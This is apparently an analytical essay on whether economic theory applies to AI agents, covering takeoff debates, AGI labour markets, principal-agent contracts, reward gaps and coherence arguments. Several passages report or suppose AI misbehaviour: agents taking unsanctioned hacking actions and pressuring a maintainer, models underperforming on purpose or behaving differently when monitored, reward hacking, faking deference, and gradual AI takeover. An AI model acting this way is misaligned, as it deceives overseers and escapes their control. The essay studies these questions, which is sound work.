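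Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to time. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. He considered this a narrow range, and argued that an AI capable of explosive self-improvement would probably take either less than a week or more than a century. He admitted that this argument was "pretty naive". It works only if each tenfold range of durations is about equally likely, but people fund, build and test AI systems over months and years, which is a reason to expect durations on that scale.

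The size of mind design space is weak evidence for the same reason. Engineers train language models on human writing and keep the ones that customers find useful, rather than picking minds at random. This makes the models more like humans in some respects, but perhaps not in others. Yudkowsky was right that nobody should assume an AI will resemble a person, but he needed evidence about how people build AIs to say how it would differ.

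### Redesign as a market in mind parts

Hanson answered this most directly in the comments under his post of 9 December. Yudkowsky had written there that the main thing missing from Hanson's models was the ability of AIs to expand their brains and redesign themselves. He thought the returns to this were much sharper than the returns to speed, let alone to numbers. Hanson replied that economists assume every kind of product can improve in cost and performance, and have many detailed models of such improvement. He said the mind parts that AIs might buy and sell in his account already included bigger hardware and better software. How easily such parts could be improved, and how much they would add to a mind's productivity, was in his words "exactly the debate we've been having".

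This is right as a point about method. Suppose that a new memory module costs $1,000 and lets an AI earn $1,500 more over the module's life. Economists can analyse that purchase without knowing how the module works. If each module also helps to design the next, they can model that too. Their equations allow fast growth, as Hanson's own variation with faster learning had shown. The dispute is then over numbers that neither man had. Models of innovation get their rates of improvement from the history of products such as computers and aircraft, and in 2008 there was no such history for parts of minds.

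Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the size of the jump. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that one AI would grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky said he expected some years of development up to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI could build nanotechnology (machines on the scale of molecules), and more improvement after that. Hanson said he was measuring total capacity to do things, roughly as one measures economic output. By that measure, before an AI can take over the world, it has to surpass one human and then grow by about ten more orders of magnitude to surpass all the others.

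But describing redesign as a trade in parts also assumes something about how minds are built. When an AI buys a better part from a supplier, its competitors can usually buy one too, and improvements spread much as Hanson expected, but an AI that rewires itself in private has nothing to sell and no reason to tell anyone. Which of these happens depends on whether minds are designed so that parts of one can be separated and used in another. Engineers can attach small trained modules to a neural network today, but they generally cannot extract a skill from one company's model and install it in another's.

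When economists say that buying a better oven made a shopper better off, they assume that the shopper still wants the same things. But an AI that replaces part of its own mind may end up with different goals. Yudkowsky thought this would usually happen if researchers with shallow insights built an AI that then improved itself haphazardly. An economist could still describe what the new agent chooses, though they would have to look inside it to know whether it will want what the old one wanted.

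Looking inside the agents can also lead to something like Hanson's world, as it did for one reader of Yudkowsky's post. The reader imagined an AI that designs processors and has no concept of wind or sunshine. It could give an AI that designs solar panels a faster chip, but it could not improve how that AI thinks about solar panels. If most AIs were specialists of this kind, knowledge would be spread even more widely among them than it is among people, and they would depend on trade more than people do.

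### A worker that comes out of a factory

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, later accused economists of a different mistake, and he used their own supply and demand curves to do so. Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, considers artificial general intelligence, or AGI. By this he means a package of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies, carrying out research and learning new trades. He asks what will happen to the price of the package, assuming that markets and the rule of law survive and that AI does not take over. (He expects that it will.)

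Economists have two well-tested principles that bear on this. The first is that workers keep their value as a population grows. Wages may dip at first, but people soon find new and useful things to do, and the demand for labour rises to match. Economists call the opposite belief, that there is only so much work to go round, the "lump of labour" fallacy. The second is that rising demand for a product raises its price only temporarily. When demand for socks quadruples, socks become expensive for a few weeks or months, until manufacturers build more factories. The price then returns to about where it was, or falls lower as manufacturers gain experience and scale.

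AGI is both a worker and a product. If the first principle prevails, an hour of AI labour stays expensive because there is always more for it to do, and people can still earn a good living alongside it. If the second prevails, AI labour becomes cheap, and people who compete with it may not earn enough to eat. Byrnes guesses that the computing for a superhuman AGI would cost well under ten cents an hour.

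A made-up market shows how the two principles conflict. Suppose that at a price of P dollars, buyers want 100/P million hours of labour a day and suppliers offer P million. The two amounts match at $10, with 10 million hours sold. If immigration quadruples the supply, the price drops to $5. If new businesses then quadruple the demand, it returns to $10, with 40 million hours sold. For socks, demand moves first and supply catches up. Both markets settle because one side moves and the other responds.

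With AGI, each response sets off another. A high price makes it profitable to manufacture more AI workers, and a low price makes it profitable for AI workers to start new businesses. Starting again from $10 and 10 million hours, the market after five years looks like this:

| Growth each year | Price of an hour | Hours sold per day |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and supply both quadruple | $10.00 | 10.2 billion |
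| Demand doubles, supply quadruples | $1.77 | 1.8 billion |
| Demand quadruples, supply doubles | $56.57 | 1.8 billion |

The price can rise, fall or stay the same, and a person who does the same work as the AI can charge no more than that price. The amount of work done grows enormously in every row. Byrnes therefore thinks that anyone who accepts both principles must expect the world economy to grow by far more than 100 per cent a year. That contradicts economists' third belief, based on good historical evidence, that economies do not grow that fast. He calls this a trilemma because no one can consistently hold all three beliefs.

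He was responding in part to Maxwell Tabarrok, who argues in *AGI will not make labor worthless* that labour's share of income has stayed at around half since 1800, even though machines have taken over almost every task that people did then. This is a fair warning against assuming that automation must ruin workers. But so far people have moved to work that machines could not do, and AGI by definition could do that work too. A reader of Byrnes's post described an economy with a hundred AIs for every person, where only 1 per cent of workers are unemployed but all of the unemployed are people. In that economy, labour as a whole could keep its share of income while human workers received nothing.

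Byrnes repeated the argument for a wider audience in an August 2025 post called *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*. He said the words "labour" and "capital" mislead people about AI. Economists learn to think of capital as things like hammers, which would be worth nothing if a trillion of them appeared in a town overnight, whereas a trillion AGIs could find things to do. He also warned against using GDP to judge how much AI has changed the world, since a new technology can be so cheap that it barely shows up in it. Finally, he complained that economics courses teach trade but neglect the option of killing people and taking their property.

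### What economists said in reply

Some economists agreed with him. Jakub Growiec of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics wrote in the comments that he felt almost exactly the same way when talking to colleagues, who usually assume without saying so that AI will always be a tool in human hands. He would replace the division between labour and capital with one between physical work and information processing, whether people or machines do it. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Growiec (2026) recalls that he used to study long-run growth believing that more was better, and now also studies the risk of human extinction. Another economist said the profession had been "brainwashed" into expecting capital always to make workers more productive.

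Other readers were less happy. One thought the post was uncharitable, because economists who dismiss the prospect of superintelligence within a decade are only saying what most academics say, and a growing number of economists take it seriously. Byrnes regretted the tone and said that next time he might write "worse" instead of "dumber", but he disagreed that the next decade was the real issue. He pointed out that people plan for the climate of 2050 and 2100, and he thought that anyone who truly expected superintelligence within fifty years would hardly think about anything else.

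The strongest objection was to his claim that the market for AGI can have no equilibrium. A market is in equilibrium when buyers want to buy as much as sellers want to sell at the current price, and economists routinely study growing economies that meet this condition at every moment. Every row of the table above is an example. Readers had raised similar points in January. One noted that a price is only "high" or "low" relative to other prices. A chip could earn its owner as much as ever while those earnings became a tiny fraction of a much larger economy, and then both principles would be true. Another pointed out that AI labour will not have a single price, since demand may grow faster than supply in one trade and more slowly in another.

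Byrnes replied in January that he meant something broader by equilibrium. If supply stood still, demand would eventually settle, and vice versa. Since both keep moving, neither settles until solar panels and factories cover the Earth. That describes rapid growth well enough, but it does not show that economists lack the tools to analyse it. Hanson's growth paper had long since treated workers as products and accepted growth far above anything on record, so he escaped the trilemma without examining how any agent works inside. Byrnes's argument needs an AI that can do a person's work and that a factory can make, and it would hold even if every AI thought exactly like a human. It is a good argument against economists who treat AGI as just a better tool, but it does little to support Yudkowsky's claim that mind design changes the answer.

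Resources may also limit growth. A reader argued that AGI would soon run short of chips and electricity, and that growth could go no faster than the slowest input allowed. Byrnes answered that engineers can usually design around a shortage, and that nature makes brains out of sugar, water and oxygen. The example of brains proves that a thinking machine needs no rare materials, but it leaves open how many years it would take to learn to build one that way.

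### Assumptions that no longer hold

Jan Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) comes closer to Yudkowsky's original complaint. Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, observes that economists reduce a very complicated world to something like ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics is usually correct, but choosing what to keep is hard, and economists learned to choose by studying people. Some of their assumptions are so basic that nobody writes them down. One is that the competitors in a market can be counted, which may be impossible if AIs copy themselves, split and merge.

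Yudkowsky's example about preferences concerns the humans who deal with AIs, not the AIs themselves. Economists generally take what people want as given, but parents can easily change what a five-year-old wants, often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. Far more capable AIs might be able to change what adults want about as easily. An economist who measured how well an AI economy satisfied human preferences would then have to ask who had shaped those preferences. Hanson's simple agents have stable desires, so they cannot be used to study this question.

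Kulveit also imagines an analysis that rests on ten assumptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, and any one of which could reverse the result if wrong. The chance that all ten are right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Yudkowsky used the opposite logic in 2008, when he said that any one of three arguments might be enough to produce a sudden takeoff. If each has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 78 per cent. Both calculations treat the claims as independent, which they are not. Yudkowsky's three arguments would all fail if improvements to minds soon stopped paying off, and few economic models have ten assumptions that could each overturn the conclusion.

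One commenter was disappointed that Kulveit had not shown a published model giving the wrong answer, since forecasts of explosive growth, or of a shrinking share of income for human workers, seemed to survive his criticisms. Kulveit named two targets, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. For details, he linked to analyses by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, which he mostly endorsed. Trammell has since questioned one of his own premises. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* suggests that full automation may never arrive, because people pay partly for a human performer when they buy some goods, such as concerts.

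Growiec, who agreed with this post too, suggested that so few economists change their assumptions because reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups and editors prefer to play safe. A small change to an existing model is therefore much easier to publish, even if the result is probably irrelevant. If he is right, a consensus among published growth models is weaker evidence about AI than Hanson thought.

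Kulveit's own discussion of comparative advantage is the best support for his view. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary should still employ him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work. For the same reason, economists often conclude that people will always have jobs alongside more capable AIs. But an AI lawyer can start another copy of itself to do the typing, for only the price of the computer time. The theory remains true, and the secretary can still find work at some wage, but Kulveit supposes that this wage might be one ten-thousandth of the legal minimum, which in the United States would be less than a tenth of a cent an hour. Explaining the job to a person would then cost more than the work was worth.

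## The view that AI agents need an economics of their own

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Koh, an economist at MIT, hold the third position in the dispute, that economists need new theories for AI agents. They consider whether it would be enough to call some of the people in an existing model AIs and change nothing else, which they call "simple relabeling".

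Hadfield and Koh give four reasons why AI agents need an economics of their own, though they see the appeal of modelling them as economists already model people. Engineers train AI systems to reach an objective with the actions and information available, and economists describe people in much the same way. The standard mathematical framework for designing such agents is a special case of a decision problem that economists already study. Language models also train on economics textbooks and choose roughly like expected utility maximisers in some experiments. Where they fall short, they often make the same mistakes as people.

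The evidence on AI agents' preferences and beliefs is thin. Researchers dispute whether language models have stable preferences, and have done little work on their beliefs. Few have checked whether an agent that reports being 80 per cent sure is right 80 per cent of the time, how it revises its estimates when new data arrive, or what it expects other agents to believe. This gap matters because preferences alone do not explain a choice, as Romeo's case showed.

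AI changes fast, so a finding about this year's agents may be false of next year's. Hadfield and Koh therefore look for differences that should persist when architectures change. For example, an owner can choose an AI agent's preferences far more freely than an employer can choose a human negotiator's. A firm often benefits from sending a negotiator who is less eager to settle than the firm is. Suppose two firms would gain $100 between them from a deal, and one sends an agent that rejects any share under $80. The other firm does best to accept $20. But if both firms send such agents, they make no deal and forgo the whole $100.

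Hadfield and Koh also argue that small differences in behaviour can grow when many agents interact. Mistakes by AI shoppers don't affect prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Suppose a million shopping agents each independently misjudge what a coat is worth to their owner, typically by $10 too high or too low. The average error is then about $10/√1,000,000, or one cent. But if all million agents are copies of a model that overvalues the coat by $10, the average error is $10 and the price will probably rise. Hadfield and Koh also cite a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. If buyers cannot perfectly distinguish ordinary machines from mutants that multiply faster, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero.

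Their last reason is that nobody can read the agents' goals. Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code, and it then advised a user with marital trouble to hire an assassin. An economist who had modelled the system as a careless programmer would not have predicted this advice.

Thin evidence and rapid change are reasons to be tentative about any theory, including a new one. Economists also have some experience working out how people's mistakes combine to affect a market. But they usually know roughly what the people in their models want, and the case for a separate economics of AI agents rests mostly on how much less economists can work out when they don't know what the agents want.

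### How much of the old economics survives

The computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman would change economics rather little. In 2015 they wrote that AI researchers were trying to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, which they called *machina economicus*. Each machine treats the others as rational too, so their joint decisions should settle into the kind of equilibrium that economists already analyse. Much of the remaining work is to design the rules under which the machines trade.

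Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, agreed that economics and modern AI share this "mythical agent". Expected utility works best in what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, where an agent knows the possibilities in advance and can always consider them before acting. Naudé thought that chatbots and search engines operated in such worlds, and so posed safety problems but no real problem of divergent values yet.

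AI agents have since begun to act outside small worlds. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier 2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer.

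*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) keeps ordinary game theory but gives the AI an unusual role. Each person can consult an AI before acting. The AI has its own information, and its actions are the messages it sends. Its preferences concern only the conversation, because it never observes what happens afterwards. Nobody can pay it, and the user can veto anything it proposes.

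In this model, even a well-meaning AI changes how people behave. Someone must write an email in one of two styles, each equally likely to be right. The right style has a payoff of 5 and the wrong one a payoff of −10. Thinking it through always reveals the right style but reduces the payoff by 4, so the writer thinks and ends up with 1. An AI then offers advice that is right 90 per cent of the time and reduces the payoff by only 1. Following it yields an average of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 2.5, so the writer relies on the advice instead of thinking. The writer is better off on average but now gets one email in ten wrong instead of none.

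If an AI's preferences differ from the user's, the user may gain nothing from it. For example, an AI that scores well for seeming helpful will tend to stress whatever is surprising about a product, even if that is unrepresentative. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which a rational user gets no benefit from such an AI, although everything it reports is true.

They assume that the user keeps a veto, which they acknowledge suits a chatbot better than an agent that buys and sells on its own. In *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, Korinek (2026) sorts AI by how much decision-making people leave to it, from calculator to adviser to delegated agent to autonomous actor. He thinks economists have studied the first two at length but have "barely begun thinking" about the other two.

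Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, takes this view furthest in a paper for the August 2026 meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Economists already study asymmetric information, where a seller knows that a car is faulty and the buyer does not, though both know what a faulty car is. Brunnermeier adds "asymmetric understanding", where an AI can predict how people will respond but people's best account of the AI is systematically wrong. His example is a move by the program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

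He thinks people do not always need to know how a thing works. Doctors used aspirin for seven decades before anyone found its mechanism, and the discovery did not change how they prescribed it. But a trading agent, unlike aspirin, may well adapt to the people regulating it. This distinction improves on Friedman's example of the leaves and Hausman's of the used car, because it specifies when an economist needs to know how an agent works. If agents will change their behaviour in response to a policy, their past behaviour is a poor guide to its effects.

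Robert Lucas made this point about people in the 1970s, and economists responded by modelling people's underlying wants, which a change of policy should not alter. Brunnermeier thinks this fails for AI agents, because their wants are unreadable and their behaviour shifts with instructions and retraining. He wants regulators to prefer blunt rules to finely tuned ones, and to keep some markets where people can trade without AI if the rest break down. He calls this preparation for an extreme scenario and expects the benefits of AI to outweigh the risks. His own example suggests that people can come to understand what an AI does, since the commentators understood AlphaGo's move once they had studied it.

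### Tools for agents that nobody can read

Hadfield and Koh ask how economists might analyse an economy of opaque agents in a "detail-free" way, and leave the question open. An answer would have to reach conclusions that hold for every agent in some wide class, so that an economist need not know which of those agents are in the economy. Economists already have a few tools for reaching such conclusions, and a small principal-agent problem shows what they can do.

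*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a worker who prospects for gold. A good result is worth $2,000 to the employer and a bad one $500. Hard work costs the worker the equivalent of $10 and brings a good result two times in three. Coasting costs nothing and brings a good result one time in three. The employer sees the gold but not the effort. At a fixed wage the worker coasts, and the gold is worth $1,000 on average instead of $1,500.

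A bonus of w dollars for a good result makes hard work worthwhile if

(2/3)w − 10 ≥ (1/3)w, so w ≥ 30

Rauba and colleagues give the bonus as $100, but $30 is enough at their effort cost of $10. The employer then pays $20 on average and keeps $1,480. The $20 is $10 more than the worker's effort cost, and economists call the difference an agency rent. The worker can earn this rent because wages cannot go below zero. If the worker received $20 after a good result and paid the employer $10 after a bad one, the incentive would be the same and the rent would disappear. An AI agent that owns nothing cannot pay the employer. Hadfield and Koh discuss the option of giving AI agents legal personhood and assets that a court could seize.

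So far only the effort is hidden. Suppose that the worker may also have a private project, worth b dollars to them, which they can pursue only while coasting. The bonus must now satisfy

(2/3)w − 10 ≥ (1/3)w + b, so w ≥ 30 + 3b

The employer cannot see b. If nine workers in ten have no project and the tenth has one worth $100, a $330 bonus would make them all work hard but leave the employer only $1,280 per worker. With the $30 bonus, the employer gets $1,480 from each of the nine and $990 from the tenth, an average of $1,431. The employer therefore does better with the smaller bonus, even though the tenth worker won't work hard. The larger bonus is more profitable only if more than about two workers in five have the project.

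As Hanson would expect, the algebra stays the same for an AI prospector, provided it weighs the bonus against its project. If training left it with no goal that money would help it reach, w has no effect on its choice, so no bonus is large enough.

The employer may also not know everything the worker can do. Suppose the worker knows an effortless method that yields $2,000 40% of the time and otherwise wrecks the mine and yields nothing. Under the $30 bonus, this method earns the worker $12 on average, compared with $10 for hard work, so the worker uses it. The employer's average income drops from $1,480 to $788.

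In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll showed that, under his assumptions, an employer who wants to guard against the worst such surprise should pay a fixed share of output. At 8 per cent, hard work earns the worker 0.08 × 1,500 − 10 = $110, and the destructive method earns 0.08 × 800 = $64. The worker therefore chooses hard work, and the employer keeps $1,380.

Paying the worker 8 per cent of the yield also guarantees the employer at least $1,265 on average, whatever methods the worker knows. The worker will give up hard work only for a method that pays at least $110, so the method must yield at least 110/0.08 = $1,375 on average, which leaves $1,265 for the employer. The guarantee costs the employer $100 when there are no surprises.

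This is close to a detail-free analysis, but it covers only what the agent can do. The guarantee still depends on the agent wanting money. Robust control, another tool Brunnermeier considers, has a similar limit. A central bank using it would start from its best model of the economy, list the ways the model might be wrong, and choose the policy whose worst result is least bad. Brunnermeier warns that the method cannot be applied directly if nobody can specify the range of things an AI might do.

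An employer who cannot use pay to secure good behaviour can try testing for it. Suppose that one AI agent in ten has a harmful goal, and that harmful agents pass a test half the time while sound ones pass 95 per cent of the time. Among the agents that pass, 5.5 per cent are harmful, so the test nearly halves the risk. But if the harmful agents can tell a test from real work and behave well during it, they also pass 95 per cent of the time, and the employer learns nothing from the result. Brunnermeier cites controlled experiments in which some models changed their behaviour when they had cues that they were being monitored.

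### Training rewards as incomplete contracts

Designers usually shape an AI's behavior by training it, not by offering it a bonus. In reinforcement learning, they write a reward function that scores what the system does, and training adjusts the system until it scores well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare this function to an employment contract in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. When OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it with the game's points, the boat kept circling through the same targets and never finished the race.

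A perfect contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, but nobody writes such contracts. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas turn out to be rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards have gaps for many of the same reasons.

| Why contracts have gaps | Why training rewards have gaps |
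|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | Designers overlook side effects |
| Drafting more terms costs time and money | So does engineering a fuller reward |
| A court could not verify some terms | Nobody knows how to train for some aims |
| The parties expect to renegotiate | Designers expect to revise the reward |
| One side hides information to gain an advantage | A powerful AI might hide information to protect its existing reward |

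They conclude that designers should expect gaps and plan for them, as economists do. Rewarding what is easy to measure can draw effort away from what is hard to measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more drilling and less creative problem-solving, so a flat salary can be better. Likewise, a self-driving car's designers can easily reward a quick arrival but not courtesy to other drivers, and may get a better driver if they reward speed less than they could.

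Another remedy from economics is to sell the business to the agent, which removes the need to measure effort. In the gold example, the worker would pay $1,490 for the mine and keep whatever it yields. Hard work would bring in $1,500 on average, which just covers the price and the $10 of effort, while coasting would lose money. The equivalent for an AI is a reward that includes everything its owner cares about, which designers do not know how to write.

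The comparison with contracts fails in situations the contract doesn't cover, where people have other reasons to avoid doing harm. Suppose a firm pays a human mover for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase is in the way. The mover walks around the vase even though the contract doesn't mention it. If the mover broke it, a court would make the mover pay for the damage, other customers would hear about it, and the mover would probably feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

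Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will need some way to consult this outside body of law and custom. Language models have since made part of this easier, because a system trained on human writing can usually tell you that people don't want their vases broken. But the system still needs a reason to act on that information, whereas a human mover already has several.

Human workers also have their own goals, whereas an AI's designers set its goal, so in principle there is no conflict. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a conflict arises whenever the AI's reward differs from what people wanted. They suggest that an AI's willingness to ask for human guidance could signal how well aligned it is, since a badly aligned system loses more by being overruled than a well aligned one. But they note that a system could fake this signal by asking often about matters on which it already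 agrees with its owner.

### Whether these tools work on AI

In 2019, Paul Christiano warned that automated systems might gradually take control of society by pursuing easily measured targets. Hanson (2019) replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that economists have not found cleverer agents harder to manage. He listed things that do make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who coordinate with one another. Most models of the problem already assume perfectly rational agents, and they predict modest rents. He asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old hiring people to manage a fortune, and doubted that the child would do worse with cleverer managers. He wrote that anyone who thinks AI is different has the burden of arguing for it.

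The points in his list of difficulties can help or hurt the employer. Copies of an AI agent are easy to replace, but they may also coordinate easily. And a perfectly rational agent in these models makes the best choice from a short list of options written by the economist. The destructive method didn't make the prospector more rational, but it added an option, which nearly halved the employer's income under the bonus. Extra capability often means extra options. Paying by share of output limited the damage, so Hanson may still be right that a well-chosen contract can work with very capable agents, as long as they want what it pays.

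Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reviewed the economic research and asked Christiano what he had meant. He replied that his scenario needs only ordinary rents. AI systems would save what they earned, and the damage would come later, when they used their accumulated influence for their own ends. If AI agents collected only 1 per cent of human-owned wealth each year and saved it all, and human and AI wealth otherwise grew at the same rate, people would own half of the total after 69 years. Principal-agent models estimate the size of these rents but do not cover what the agents do with them.

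Carlier and Davidson also found that few models have an agent smarter than its principal, and that small changes in assumptions can reverse the results. After a reader pointed out that some standard models have no rents, they softened their claim that AI agents would earn rents to a claim that they could. The example of the mine supports the weaker claim, since the worker's rent depended on a floor under wages.

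Hanson objected to the review in the comments. He had only said where the burden of argument lay, and he thought one could make the same complaint about fragile assumptions against any theory in any field. He also disputed the review's treatment of models in which the principal does not know about some of the agent's options. Economists had told Carlier and Davidson that the conclusions of such models follow too directly from the assumptions to be informative. Hanson replied that the same is true of supply and demand. His argument is the stronger one here, because the share contract is a simple result of this kind and is quite useful.

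Hanson's argument assumes that institutions can detect and punish agents who abuse their position. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Stuart Armstrong says he thinks nobody can count on this with powerful AI. One reader of Carlier and Davidson's review answered that people will mostly delegate to AIs by setting the AIs' motives, so the "contract" will enforce itself. But an AI will also follow a reward that was specified wrongly, as the boat did.

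Rauba and colleagues are the most confident that existing economic tools apply to AI agents. They consider systems in which a supervising AI divides a task among other AIs, and they list what the supervisor cannot see, including the material each subordinate has worked through and much of its reasoning. They argue that economists already have names and remedies for an agent that hides its goals or its effort. Their diagnosis is persuasive, but most of the remedies are payments, penalties or tests. Payments and penalties work only if the agent cares about them, and tests work only if the agent cannot recognise them.

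Brunnermeier gives the fullest case against applying standard economics to AI agents. In the usual problem, an employer does not know how hard someone worked, but with an AI, the whole decision rule is hidden. An audit may produce records that nobody can interpret. Asking the AI about its goals does not help much either, because the answer comes from the same opaque process. He is right about audits of reasoning, but the share contract needed no such audit, because the employer only had to weigh the gold. The old economics still works where people can measure results and the agent values its share of them. It is least useful for long, open-ended tasks whose results are hard to judge.

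### What people can see inside an AI agent

An employer who could look inside the agent would need fewer of these devices. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens in a neural network in terms that people understand. They have identified some recognisable features inside large models, but Brunnermeier concludes that current methods often cannot reliably explain why a model made a complex decision from a record of its internal activity. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, researchers may be able to show which facts about the applicant influenced the result, or what change would have reversed it, without knowing how the model reached its decision. A model's own step-by-step explanation can help people find errors, but they have to check it by varying the inputs, testing the model's behaviour or examining its internal mechanisms.

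Even an unreliable view of the inside can be economically valuable. Suppose the mine's owner has a monitor that catches a coasting worker half the time and never flags a hard-working one, and anyone caught loses the bonus. Coasting then earns the bonus one time in six instead of one in three, so the bonus needed falls from $30 to $20 and the worker's rent falls from $10 to about $3. If the monitor catches only one coasting worker in ten, the bonus needed falls to about $27.

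Hadfield and Koh suggest that monitoring AI agents for effort might be unnecessary because, although most people dislike work, designers could in principle build agents that do not shirk. Brunnermeier likewise attributes an AI's failings to gaps in its reward rather than to the shirking that economists study in people. But an agent can hold back effort without finding work unpleasant. In 2024 experiments by Meinke and colleagues, which Brunnermeier cites, advanced models deliberately underperformed on tests of their capabilities. An employer who saw only the scores would have thought the models less capable than they were. The researchers designed the situations to elicit this behaviour, so the results show that it is possible but not how common it is in ordinary use.

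## Whether competition and training make agents economically rational

Bonuses and share contracts work only on an agent whose choices are consistent. If an AI prospector preferred a share of the gold to a wage, the wage to a bonus, and the bonus to the share, no employer could find the contract the AI liked best. Hanson assumed consistency in his models. Yudkowsky thought AIs were more like economic agents than humans are, and expected them to be more consistent. The usual argument is that inconsistent agents waste money, so anything that makes agents more successful, whether competition, training or self-redesign, should also make them more consistent.

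### How inconsistent preferences lose money

Ann was caught in a money pump when she paid three fees to get her own strawberries back. The same could happen to an AI purchasing agent that prefers computer supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, in each case by more than $1. The agent starts with $300 in cash and a contract with C, and a broker charges it $1 for each swap, from C to B, B to A, and A back to C. After 100 rounds of these three swaps, the agent has the same contract it started with and has spent all its cash.

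This version of the money pump works only on an agent that considers one offer at a time. Suppose the agent knows that the broker will make just these three offers and will leave at the first refusal. It can work out that if it accepted the second offer, it would also accept the third and end up with C, $3 poorer. Because it prefers B to C, it accepts the first offer and refuses the second, having paid $1 for a contract it likes better. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has designed more elaborate pumps, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), for agents that know every offer in advance.

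Inconsistent beliefs can also cost money. An agent might think there is a 60 per cent chance that copper will rise this week and a 60 per cent chance that it won't. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if copper rises, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay $1 whatever happens, so the agent is certain to lose 20 cents. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

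In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem that economists use to justify expected utility. It assumes completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. If someone prefers $2 to $1, and $1 to death, continuity requires that they accept a small enough risk of death to get $2 instead of $1. People do something similar when they cross a busy road to get to a cheaper shop.

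Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses as if maximising expected utility if and only if it meets all four conditions. They also showed where the utilities come from. The walker gave carrying the umbrella a 7, on a scale from 0 for a soaking to 10 for a dry walk with free hands. This means that the walker would be equally happy to carry the umbrella or to take a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the dry walk and a 30 per cent chance of the soaking. Completeness ensures that the walker can compare the umbrella with every such gamble, and continuity ensures that one of the gambles is exactly as good. Independence then lets the walker use 7 in place of the umbrella when valuing more complicated gambles.

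An economist can use this theorem to describe an agent that meets its four conditions, but needs some other reason to expect that an AI will meet them. The theorem does not show that an agent that violates them would lose money to a broker.

### Omohundro's argument from self-improvement

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro offered such a reason fifteen months before Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) found the name *homo economicus* ironic because the model describes humans badly and would describe AIs much better. He thought it hard to argue that an AI with a complicated history would happen to obey a list of axioms, so he asked what an AI would lose by disobeying them.

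Anything an agent does takes space, time, matter and usable energy. Omohundro called it a vulnerability when an agent uses these up without any benefit by its own standards. His example is someone whose preferences among San Francisco, Berkeley and Palo Alto form a loop, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting fuel and time even if nobody exploits this. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, from the same year, he argued that self-improvement leads AIs to the design von Neumann described, whatever design they start with.

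Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, contrasted self-improving AI with evolution, which removes only the flaws that matter in situations that actually arise. When he was younger, a bird spent a month attacking its own reflection in the bumper of his family's car. If the species had evolved among shiny bumpers, birds that ignored them would have had more offspring. Markets have the same limitation, since traders can exploit only the mistakes they have found. Omohundro said that a self-improving AI would instead look for every possible vulnerability in itself and would have an incentive to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

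Training is more like the bird's evolution than like this self-inspection, because it corrects a mistake only if the mistake lowers the system's score in a situation that comes up during training. If nobody offers the system a circular chain of swaps, it could keep a circular preference indefinitely. Omohundro's stronger conclusion requires an AI that can examine and rewrite its own design, which would be difficult for an opaque system.

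*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) disputes the premise that AIs would choose to improve themselves. Omohundro himself gave a reason for them to hesitate. An AI that accidentally changed its goals while improving its software would spend the rest of its existence pursuing something it does not now want. He thought AIs would respond by studying themselves carefully before changing anything, and that people could not prevent them from improving themselves.

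### An agent that avoids the pump without ranking everything

AI safety researchers later spoke of "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes do worse by its own standards than it could have done. Yudkowsky made the best-known case in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which compares the theorems to spotlights shining on the same structure from different angles. *There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), reports that none of them proves this claim about expected utility.

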